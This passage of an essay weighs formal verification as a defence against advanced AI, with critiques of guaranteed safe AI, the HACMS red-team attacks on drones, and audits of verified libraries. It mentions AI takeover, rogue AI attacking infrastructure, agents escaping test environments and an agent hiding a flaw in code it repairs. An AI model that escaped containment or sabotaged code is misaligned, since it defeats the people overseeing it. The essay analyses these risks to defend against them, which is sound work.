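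A software proof can also fail to protect a system because it makes false assumptions about the hardware. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack that works on most memory chips. A program reads certain rows of memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighboring rows, which attackers can use to discover cryptographic keys. A proof that treats memory as reliable does not cover this attack. Similarly, he warns that an adversary who interferes with the making of steel beams can invalidate engineers' otherwise good models of how the beams bend. He concludes that the most important infrastructure needs proofs that hold against "any agent which obeys the laws of physics". Producing such proofs is a much larger job than verifying software.

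Yet Goldhaber and Omohundro also write that expanding the "formally safe zone" would make takeover by AI more difficult, which sounds like a partial payoff. The two claims are consistent only if the attacker has limits. Reducing the number of gaps from three hundred to three does not stop an attacker who can find them all, but it does hinder one who has to search for a month and might get caught.

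One reply to Omohundro is layered defense. An attacker needs only one entry point, but has to get through every layer when defenses stand one behind another. If there are four independent layers and the attacker beats each with probability 0.5, the chance of getting through all four is about 6 percent. Security engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next.

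But layers alone don't stop a very capable attacker. If the attacker beats each layer with probability 0.99, it gets through all four 96 percent of the time. Layers that share a kernel or staff also tend to fail together. A verified layer's strength, however, does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, as long as its trusted base holds. So a proof can be worth more inside a layered defense than alone, and it is worth most when the other layers are weakest.

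Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the fuller reply. Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework with Dalrymple, defends the "anytime" portfolio as a way to get the most from whatever methods are feasible at each stage of AI progress. She limits her claims to a range of AI capability. The range starts with systems that could significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, for which she thinks today's testing and training methods are probably insufficient. It ends with systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles from inside a computer, and she makes no promises about systems more capable than that.

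Ammann thinks a defense is still useful if AI outgrows it within a few years, as long as something better is ready by then. This is a good answer if takeoff is slow enough for people to replace each method in time.

The adversary argument refutes the idea that a few proofs could contain a superintelligence for years while the rest of the infrastructure is unchanged. It is a much weaker objection to using the same proofs to stop human criminals or the first dangerous AI systems, because they have to spend time and money searching for gaps.

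### Everyone else's AI

A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so its value to the world depends on what other developers do, as under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

How much partial adoption of gatekeepers helps depends on how dangerous an unguarded system is. Suppose five developers can build catastrophic AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a gatekeeper. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If one developer installs a perfect gatekeeper, it falls to 34 percent, a substantial gain. If each developer's chance is instead 90 percent, the same gatekeeper lowers the total only from 99.999 to 99.99 percent, and only universal adoption helps much. People who say that a gatekeeper protects the world only if everyone uses one are assuming something like the second case. Anyone who expects advanced AI to be hostile by default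 should also assume this.

The first companies to volunteer for a gatekeeper would also probably be the ones that were already careful, so they would reduce the total risk least. Suppose that one of the five developers would cause a catastrophe with probability 2 percent and the other four with probability 12 percent each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 41 percent, but a gatekeeper at the careful company now lowers it by only about one percentage point.

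Competition could make this worse. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Customers may then move to a developer that doesn't require them. Even if all the large companies agreed to require proofs, some models would remain outside the agreement. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked within a week. They write that people with bad intentions can freely run open models on whatever hardware they can get.

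Ammann answers that proofs are unusually good at winning adoption among parties who don't trust each other, because anyone can check them. With a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could even show rivals that a training run had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about it. It would be much harder to build the same trust on one company's own tests. Ammann also expects the approach to need fewer resources over time, because developers can reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI system.

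In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out a gap in this reply. A rival government has no simple way to check that the machine its inspectors see matches the one described in the proof, because the machine could have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures to tie the proof to the system and build checks into the chips, but she accepts that the chips must then be secure against tampering. So the proposal meant to win over other developers needs trustworthy hardware first, which is one of the harder parts of the complete program.

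Another reply is to put the safeguard where fewer parties have to adopt it. A DNA synthesizer that refuses to make certain pathogens will do so whichever company's AI sent the order, so the synthesizer makers are the ones who need to adopt the safeguard. Chips are another such place. Omohundro argues that provable hardware protections would let people put hard limits on AI systems' computing power and their ability to copy themselves. This doesn't remove the adoption threshold, since one unprotected synthesizer on the market may be enough to make a pathogen.

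Persuading people to adopt provably safe systems takes time that a short development window may not allow. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated that their agenda was at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. The commenter expected AI to do much of the technical work, and worried more about changing how people behave and replacing old physical equipment. Omohundro replied that programmers only need to have AI systems do the proving, but he suspected that the big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters. The post recommends preparing plans and small working demonstrations, such as a provably secure camera system, for when the public demands protection. This gives unadopted work some value, but only after a disaster small enough to recover from.

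The adoption argument defeats the claim that one developer's gatekeepers will make the world safe from AI. But a developer can still use them to keep its own systems within limits, and a government can require them for the equipment in its own country.

### Too narrow or too hard

Critics also argue that people can write good world models only for small, orderly parts of the world, where little of the danger from advanced AI lies. This objection applies to the complete program as much as to its parts.

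Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests software with randomly generated inputs, and he declined an offer to co-author the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In a reply to Ammann's post, he complained that advocates describe guaranteed safe AI as suited to well-understood closed domains when arguing that it can work, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when arguing that it matters. He conceded that the two claims often come from different people, but said this made it no less frustrating. He called the agenda "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration.

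The first of three objections in Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that an AI model's weights are impossible to reason about formally, even when there are only a few billion of them. Ammann largely agrees, and says that the guarantees concern the world model instead. Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that someone must then show that the world model matches the real world, so he thinks the problem has merely moved. He would rather have researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why.

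His last objection is to proposals to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He likes verified tools, but expects machine learning to outperform them at the tasks it does best. He also doubts that they would remain only tools, because someone will turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

Dickson's essay argues for the second half of the dilemma. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. A proof about the landing would have required a complete model of the physics and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson thinks both are out of reach for the threats that worry people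 most. At best he expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He concludes that provably safe DNA synthesizers are not coming, and that if proofs are unavailable for simpler dangers, nobody should expect them for loss of control.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. She argues that we can show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out that any pair lets the virus in. A model this cautious would also block some useful gene therapies. The example answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do, but it covers a single route to harm. A DNA sequence that codes for a poison can kill without entering a cell in this way, so people have to list the routes, and they may miss one.

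She has a similar answer to the complaint about short periods. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, a powerful AI system controls a machine such as a drone, with a simple trusted controller as backup. The verifier checks only that in the next couple of steps the drone will stay in a state from which the simple controller could still land it, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. If the check fails, the simple controller takes over. A guarantee that covers only two steps can protect an entire flight this way, if the model of the drone is right.

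But Ammann accepts much of the first half of the dilemma. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and she does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. For AI that has become too dangerous to talk to, she wants a secure container that releases only answers in domains that suit the approach. This position is consistent, but it leaves open how much of what people want from such AI falls within those domains. The less that does, the more tempted people will be to open the container.

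### Too late to help

Some critics add that the plan can work only with the help of AI so capable that the danger has already arrived. Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs, and Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems already succeed in 82 percent of attempts to write verified code in Dafny. But Dickson considers modeling and specification harder than proof, and sees no comparable progress there. If those steps need superintelligence, the method would arrive only after the danger it is meant to prevent.

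Tegmark and Omohundro worry about a version of this problem. They want AI systems to turn what they have learned into ordinary code that people can verify, but they note that humans are the only species that does this fairly well. The ability may therefore require roughly human-level AI, and by then, according to some researchers, it is already too late. Tegmark and Omohundro propose instead that a second AI system study the inner workings of the first and extract its algorithms. Ammann has the more modest hope that AI assistants will suggest parts of a world model and point out surprising consequences while human experts stay in charge. Whether such assistants can speed up the work enough depends partly on how fast AI improves at it.

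The objection that provable safety will come too late applies only to the parts of the program that need very advanced AI. It is a serious problem for a world model of the whole economy, but not for a verified kernel, since people built one by hand years ago.

Critics and advocates did agree on one small test. Goldhaber and Omohundro's post proposed a provably unpickable mechanical lock, and Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. To win, he needs a formally verified design by the end of 2026, with at least three physical copies and at least a thousand distinct keys. By the end of 2027, experts who have seen the design must have tried and failed to pick the lock.

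A lock is a fair test because it is about as closed and well understood as a physical domain can be, yet it has to withstand clever people in the real world. At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. This suggests that a good part of a short window can pass before anyone begins even a demonstration that fits on a workbench and needs nobody's permission, though it tells us little about whether a proof about a physical lock is possible.

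## What have verified components delivered inside systems that were mostly unverified?

Goldhaber's unpickable lock is still only a bet, but engineers have for years put formally verified software into working aircraft, browsers and data centers, where most of the surrounding code had no proofs. Professional attackers have since tried to break some of these systems, and researchers have searched others for bugs, so we can check which attacks and bugs the proofs prevented and which they didn't.

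### A helicopter with the attackers already inside

The best-documented case is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program of DARPA, the American military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work from its managers' point of view. The aircraft researchers had two vehicles: a hobby quadcopter that everyone in the program could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

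Before anyone changed the software, DARPA gave a Red Team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the testers compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study.

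The researchers started with the quadcopter. They replaced about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, much of it with programs in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors such as writing outside a program's own area. They also proved three things about the whole system:

- It has no memory errors of this kind.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

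The Red Team came back for another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in over the radio link.

A quadcopter with almost entirely new software is an unusually easy case, since few organizations can replace everything. For the next phase, the researchers therefore deliberately added insecure software. They gave the quadcopter a second computer for communication and mission planning, which ran the encryption code and, separated from it only by seL4, a camera application on ordinary Linux.

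### How seL4 keeps programs apart

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. It is a microkernel, which means that it contains only those parts of an operating system that need full control of the machine. A program running on top of it can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that names one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel keeps these tokens itself, and programs can only refer to them.

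The kernel's developers proved that the C code does what its specification describes. From this they derived three further guarantees, which they explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Given a suitable set of starting permissions:

- no program can ever gain more permissions than the policy allows;
- no program can change data that the policy does not let it change;
- no program can learn anything about another program without permission, except possibly through timing, which the proof leaves out.

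On one type of processor they extended the proof to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler there.

On the quadcopter, the designers put a small encryption component between Linux and the flight computer. Commands could reach the flight computer only through this component, which forwarded them only if they carried the right credentials. Linux could send it messages but could not read its memory, which held the keys. The designers could therefore conclude that neither Linux nor the camera software could steer the aircraft, without knowing anything about either, as long as the kernel enforced the boundaries and the encryption component worked.

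DARPA then gave the Red Team root (administrator) access to the Linux side to simulate an attack that had already succeeded there. After six weeks, the testers had not broken out of the Linux partition or disrupted the flight controls. In one test, they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter in the same way. In February 2017 it took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board (two test pilots, according to DARPA), and flew its route under cyberattack. In one attack, a compromised maintenance device plugged into a USB socket injected a virus. In another, the camera software tried to change the route so that the helicopter would leave its permitted airspace. The attacks damaged some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's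 safe operation.

Much of the helicopter's software still had no proof at the end, as this overview of the final design shows.

| Part | What backed it | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel on the mission computer | Proofs of correctness and separation | Control the whole mission computer |
| Encryption, communication and mission manager | Ivory, which prevents memory errors but does not prove that the code does the right thing | Send commands to the flight computer |
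| Network component | Ordinary C, carefully written | Alter or inject packets, which would fail the encryption check |
| Camera software on Linux | Nothing; the engineers expected holes | Send false data to the mission manager, which checks it |
| Operating system of the flight computer | A commercial product without a proof | Interfere with flying, but only the mission computer connects it to the outside |

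Cofer and colleagues also applied the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier to the helicopter's communications. Several ground stations can exchange messages with the aircraft under a military protocol, and each has its own level of authority. The engineers proved, on a model of the design, that the helicopter would not act on a message from a station whose authority was too low.

### What the Red Team did not test

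In its final report, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems" and found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components. This is strong evidence because the attackers knew everything about the design and started from inside, although their target was limited.

The program assumed that the hardware was correct, which put attacks like Rowhammer out of scope. It also assumed strong encryption and excluded radio jamming. It treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even a command to crash, so a stolen operator's key would have defeated the design. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack on drones that the HACMS approach does not stop on its own.

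The chain of proofs also had gaps. Cofer and colleagues built the final software with a tool that was mostly unverified. The seL4 developers acknowledge that the link between their theorems and the security analysis of the whole aircraft was an informal argument. The Red Team might have found a mistake in these places and did not, which is reassuring but doesn't prove there were none.

The test lasted six weeks, and the testers were paid and had the source code. In August 2021, DARPA also invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021), of the team behind seL4, reported that they all failed. This is weaker evidence than the six-week test, because a public challenge attracts whoever happens to be there. Nearly all published accounts of the program also come from people who ran it or took part in it.

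### Why the kernel came first

Boeing started with the layer underneath its software instead of rewriting the most worrying parts one at a time. The seL4 developers compare this sequence to making an old building safe against earthquakes.

1. The engineers took the existing mission software, unchanged, and ran all of it in one virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got into any part of the software could still reach the rest.
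2. They split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. From then on the kernel contained a break-in.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption, as small separate programs and left the camera in its Linux machine.
4. They worked out what the whole system could guarantee, given the strength of each part.

The entry-point example shows why the order matters. Suppose the mission software has three parts, the camera, the network code and the mission manager, each independently open to attack with probability 0.5. Without separation, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Rewriting the mission manager to cut its risk to 0.1 lowers the total only to 0.775, because an attacker can still get in through the camera or the network code.

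A verified kernel that keeps the parts separate lowers the chance from 0.875 to 0.5 before any rewriting, because only a break-in at the mission manager now matters. The same rewriting then lowers it to 0.1. Both orders reach the same final chance, but halfway through the work, the team that began with separation has 48 percent of the total benefit, compared with 13 percent for the team that began with rewriting.

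In the payoff model, separation makes a back-loaded payoff closer to proportional, because each improvement keeps its value whatever happens to neighboring components.

This also explains why the program produced results so fast. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports on its *SMACCM* project page that the kernel was running on the helicopter's hardware in March 2014 and that the helicopter flew with it in July 2015. Fisher and colleagues write that the flight tests came 18 months earlier than planned.

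But HACMS did not have to produce its most important proof, because the seL4 kernel had already been proved correct, which took eleven person-years. Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 and the CompCert compiler were the reason DARPA believed the program could succeed. Researchers who needed a new kernel would have to write and verify it before starting the rest of their work.

The method is also limited to properties that the separation itself can enforce, such as the camera's inability to steer. It cannot guarantee that the mission manager chooses a sensible route, because that depends on what happens inside one large component. The seL4 developers expect diminishing returns where a property depends on many trusted components or on large ones, or where the structure changes while the system runs.

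Adoption has lagged behind the demonstrations. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to one of the HACMS contractors, did not report finishing an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software for autonomous aircraft until eight years after the flight in Arizona. If the development window is short, the delay between a convincing test and ordinary use may matter more than the time the proofs take.

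### Proofs in browsers and data centers

Verified cryptographic code spread much more widely. HACL\* is a library of verified encryption, signature and hashing routines written by researchers at Inria in France, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its code runs in the Firefox browser and Linux. Bhargavan, who helped create the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that it has 245,000 lines of verified source, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

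Cryptography suits verification unusually well. The routines work with numbers too large for a processor to handle in one piece, so programmers split them up and carry digits from one piece to the next, as in school arithmetic. Random tests will probably miss a forgotten carry that matters for one input in billions, but a proof has to cover that input. The specification comes from a published standard that rarely changes, and the interface is small, with bytes going in and bytes coming out.

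Bhargavan reports on the library's use from 2017 to 2026. Twice, developers found mistakes in the high-level specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines, for instance in the code that handles the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number. Those lines make up little more than 1 percent of the generated code. He is describing his own project, but its many independent users could have contradicted him.

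Other large libraries now include verified routines too. SandboxAQ's *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* names Google's BoringSSL, Mozilla's NSS and Amazon's AWS-LC. These routines don't make a browser secure, because an attacker who takes over the browser through a bug in its video player can read the page after the verified routine has decrypted it. The proofs removed one class of errors from one layer, and users benefited as soon as each routine shipped.

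Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, uses proofs to check the rules its customers write about who may access their data. These rules get complicated, and customers make mistakes. For example, a company that wants only its employees to read a set of files might write a rule that allows everyone except a list of blocked addresses. Amazon's tool Zelkova, which Amazon has described publicly since 2018, translates the rule into a logical formula and uses an automatic solver to look for any request that the rule allows but the customer meant to forbid. Here the solver would immediately find one, such as a request from a stranger who is not on the list. If the solver shows that no such request exists, that result covers every possible request.

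The guarantee covers only the rule as written. It does not help if an employee's password leaks or if the company asked the wrong question. But each check is useful by itself to one customer on the day it runs, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a proportional payoff.

Keeping customers apart is a harder problem because their programs often share a physical machine. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine with its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small component that separates customers' virtual machines, and Amazon says it has been formally verified. As in HACMS, the proof covers the thin layer between programs, not the programs themselves. The engine is too new to have a track record, and customers on older processors do not get it.

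Weak proofs about a lot of code can also be useful. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a tool at Facebook that checks each change to the company's mobile apps in less than ten minutes. It looks for only two common kinds of error, and programmers must address what it finds before their change is merged.

### Where the bugs were

Bhargavan and the HACMS participants had reasons to present their work well. Three groups of outsiders went looking for failures.

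John Regehr's group at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), they built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has exactly one correct result and prints a number that summarizes its computation. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the numbers. If one number differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 came out larger than 255.

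They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program, and found errors, some of which made it produce wrong code without warning. These errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. According to Fisher and colleagues, they were in the front end, which reads the source code, and in the model of the hardware. In the proved middle of the compiler, where every other compiler had errors, the testers found none in about six years of processor time. CompCert's developers then fixed and verified the front end, so the testing also showed them what to prove next.

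Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, put the number of CompCert bugs at 11. Their own study examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives when one fails. The rules by which the servers agree are notoriously easy to get wrong. Over more than eight months, the team read the code and specifications and built a tool that tested the programs by duplicating or reordering network packets and interrupting writes to disk.

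"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. The study found none in the agreement rules, despite a specific search for them there.

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it deleted the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. That code ran out of stack memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was valid, but it assumed that this memory never runs out.

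The verification tools had stranger errors. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The program that managed the verification read only the first message in the output, so it missed the crash message and reported success. It would have approved any program, including one that asserted something false.

One specification error concerned duplicate requests, which IronFleet handled correctly although its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate handling by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include duplicate handling. The disagreement illustrates the danger, because a programmer relying on the library could have held either view.

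For comparison, the team examined 555 bug reports from one year on four popular unverified systems. Twelve concerned the agreement rules, with at least one in each system. The proofs therefore seem to have eliminated a type of error that experienced teams still make. But these errors made up only 2 percent of the reports, while 70 percent concerned storage and management tools. The two groups of systems can't be compared directly because the unverified ones are far larger and have many more users. Still, the figures suggest that a proof about the most difficult part of a program can leave most of its failures untouched.

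### The quarrel over libcrux

The most recent case is libcrux, a library by Cryspen, a company Bhargavan co-founded. Some of Symbolic Software's reports call the company CE Labs. Libcrux wraps older HACL\* code and adds new routines in Rust for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software audited libcrux by examining the boundary between its proved and unproved code.

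Symbolic Software's list of findings has grown from the first five in February 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the specifications and proofs. The three in ML-KEM are a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the program packs data, and the one in ML-DSA is a wrong description of multiplication. By April, Symbolic Software's count had reached sixteen, across six projects from the developer of libcrux (*The Verification Facade*, 2026).

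The four inside the verified part are the most interesting because Bhargavan had written on 12 February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. That could still be true, since a specification can omit a step while the program computes the right answer, and Cryspen tests its programs against standard examples. But a correct program cannot satisfy a specification that requires a different answer. If the proof goes through anyway, some step in it must be wrong, and the proof would not catch a real error that someone introduced later.

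The wrong description of multiplication is worse because the proof checker can derive other false statements from it, even though every step is formally valid. To use fast processor instructions, developers have to describe by hand what each one does, and the checker accepts these descriptions without proof.

Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the build system accepted false proofs because it did not check proofs by default. Bhargavan writes that every code change has to pass verification again before the developers accept it. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the automatic verification run skipped the modules in question. Nearly all the faults were in the trusted base. No proof checker, here or in the CompCert and distributed-systems studies, was found to have checked an invalid proof and accepted it.

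Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories".

Cryspen's project page for *libcrux* calls it "a formally verified cryptographic library". This description gave false assurance, since a programmer who read only that page would have expected more than the proofs covered. Bhargavan explained in his reply that not all of the library's code is verified yet, that the verified modules change over time, and that people should talk to the developers before using it. He also announced that the company had begun to rewrite its documentation to be more precise.

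There is less evidence that such misunderstandings cause harm. Showing harm would require finding users who dropped other precautions because of a proof, and nobody looked for them in these investigations. Signal's decryption failures came from an ordinary bug that would have done the same damage in a library without any proofs. So the penalty for false assurance in the payoff model remains a guess. The libcrux case does show that even well-meaning experts can claim far more than they have proved.

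### When a partial proof paid

In all these cases, the proved part held up far better than the unverified parts around it, so the value of a partial proof depended mainly on how those parts could harm the proved one.

A narrow interface helped because it left fewer assumptions to get wrong. The link between Linux and the quadcopter's encryption component only passed messages. Verdi's proved core needed a file system, a network and plenty of memory, each of which behaves oddly in rare situations, and most of its bugs were there. The number of lines of code is a poor guide to this risk, since Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in components of only a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs assumed.

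Isolation determined whether a failure in one component could harm the others. HACMS isolated its components, so its engineers could accept in advance that the camera software might fail. A verified encryption routine inside a larger C program usually lacks this isolation, because a memory error elsewhere in the program can overwrite its data. Verification still removes the routine's own errors, but that is a smaller benefit than protecting everything behind a barrier.

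Stable specifications let a proof keep its value. HACL\* implements algorithms that had been standard for years, and its developers report two specification errors in nine years. Libcrux implements new standards in code that is still changing, and Kobeissi found four errors in its specifications and proofs within months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since he was searching hard for errors while HACL\*'s users were mostly just using it. But when code changes every week, its proofs have to be rerun every week, and somebody has to notice when they fail.

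Users also need to know what the guarantee does not cover. A short development window makes this information simpler to provide but also easier to overlook. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon handled them better because it systematically documented what the proofs covered and ran the proofs automatically with every change.

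## Would verified infrastructure reduce the risks from advanced AI?

The verified helicopter, kernel and encryption routines protected people against human attackers. Gatekeepers are meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and success against human attackers may do little toward that goal. Dalrymple thinks it does help. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from when he still ran the program, he said that protecting the public from AI partly means hardening critical computer systems, because general AI lets more people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

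Verified software could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by leaving fewer exploitable flaws in power, water and transport systems, making model weights harder to steal, containing AI systems more reliably, and giving people more time for other measures. These routes are largely independent, so some can work even if others fail.

### Attacks on power, water and transport

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple said that a rogue AI would at present attack mostly through computers, and that defenders can in principle shut out such attacks, whereas attacks with biological weapons are much harder to stop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, explains why computer attacks can be shut out. A "pure cyber" attack sends bits through wires to make code do something its designers did not intend, so if engineers can prove that the code never does such things,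 the attacker has no flaws to exploit.

ARIA's definition excludes tricking employees, wrong settings, tampering with products before delivery, and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use to work out its secret key. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of all cyberattacks. Perfect software everywhere would therefore leave 60 to 70 percent of the cost in place, and more if attackers changed their methods. If they replaced half of the blocked attacks with phishing emails that did the same damage, the saving would shrink to 15 to 20 percent.

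These shares describe ordinary crime. An AI system trying to cause a blackout might rely more on purely cyber attacks because it can't physically open a cabinet, or less if it is good at deceiving employees. Verified infrastructure also does nothing about a catastrophe that bypasses infrastructure, such as an engineered virus.

### A firewall for a pumping station

In late 2025 Dalrymple's favorite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between two points over the open internet. He told ARIA that power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. A water company with a hundred remote pumping stations would have to lease or maintain a hundred dedicated lines, while the internet already reaches most of the stations and lets engineers log in from home. But it also lets anyone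 in the world send data to the equipment, some of which was built when only the control room could reach it.

The firewall could consist of two small devices, one in the control room and one at the station. A plausible design would work like this:

1. An operator sends the command "open valve 3" to the device in the control room.
2. The device encrypts the command and adds a counter and an authentication code, which only someone with the secret key can compute.
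3. The message crosses the internet, where attackers may read, copy, alter or delete it.
4. The device at the station checks the message's length, code and counter. If all three are right, it passes the command to the pump controller. Otherwise it discards the message.

Engineers would then prove that, whatever sequence of bytes arrives from the internet, the station's device never writes outside its own memory, never reveals the key, and forwards only commands that the control room's device sent, each at most once. The "at most once" guarantee needs the counter, because without it an attacker could record a genuine "open valve 3" command and send it again later.

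The proof does not establish who is sending the commands. If an attacker takes over an operator's computer with a phishing email, the firewall forwards the attacker's valid commands and the theorem is still true. The network may also be configured so that traffic bypasses the firewall, for example through a modem that a contractor left connected directly to the pump controller for remote maintenance. One of the example targets in ARIA's call is software that decides which devices may join an encrypted network. It treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input, so if an employee registers an attacker's laptop by mistake, the verified software will connect it.

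Someone who breaks into an unstaffed station can also plug a laptop into the cable behind the device. An attacker can stop every command from arriving by flooding the connection with junk traffic. The proof does not rule this out, so the station must be able to run safely without instructions.

The firewall therefore restores roughly the security of the dedicated wire, and adds a little more, since someone who tapped an old wire could often inject commands. It matters most against large-scale attacks. If a hundred stations use the same unverified remote-access product, one flaw could give an attacker access to all of them in an afternoon, while breaking into cabinets takes a person at every site. The firewall blocks that remote attack. The main exception is the control room, where one stolen login may still give access to all hundred stations.

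### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's gatekeepers, monitoring or usage rules. ARIA therefore includes the software that runs trained models for users in its call, and asks for proofs that the weights stay confidential and unaltered.

Such proofs would not stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the weights, or a supplier from tampering with the hardware. They are irrelevant if the developer publishes the weights. If a rival trains an equally capable model six months later, preventing theft of the first model's weights gains six months.

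Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that AI companies are already moving up RAND's five-level scale of security for model weights. He said that current technology can't reach level 5, the highest, but he expects it to be attainable in a few years because companies have enough reason to fear espionage. If he is right, companies would do part of the work anyway, so a public research program adds less here than it seems to, as in the payoff model. But a company mainly considers its own losses from a theft, and the harm to everyone else may justify much more security than the company would buy.

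### Containing AI agents

ARIA's examples also include software to restrict AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The software would work like seL4's capabilities, and its designers assume that someone may have hijacked the agent. An agent fixing a bug might get one token for a folder and another for a test server. It could also pass these tokens, or weaker versions of them, to a second agent. A proof would rule out any other access.

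People still have to hand out the right tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had cases in 2026 of AI agents getting from test environments into outside systems, and it attributed them to configuration errors. Verified software of this kind could make such errors rarer because it gives agents no access by default, but it cannot stop a person from granting too much. An agent can also do harm with legitimate access, for example by hiding a flaw in code it was asked to repair.

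Another example target is a verified output path, where a proof would guarantee that everything an AI system produces passes through a fixed series of filters before it has any effect. As ARIA says, the proof would not show whether a filter recognizes a dangerous output.

Dalrymple considers the box "the easy part". In his view the hard part is getting useful work out of a superintelligent system that nobody can safely talk to, and verified infrastructure does not help with that.

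### More time

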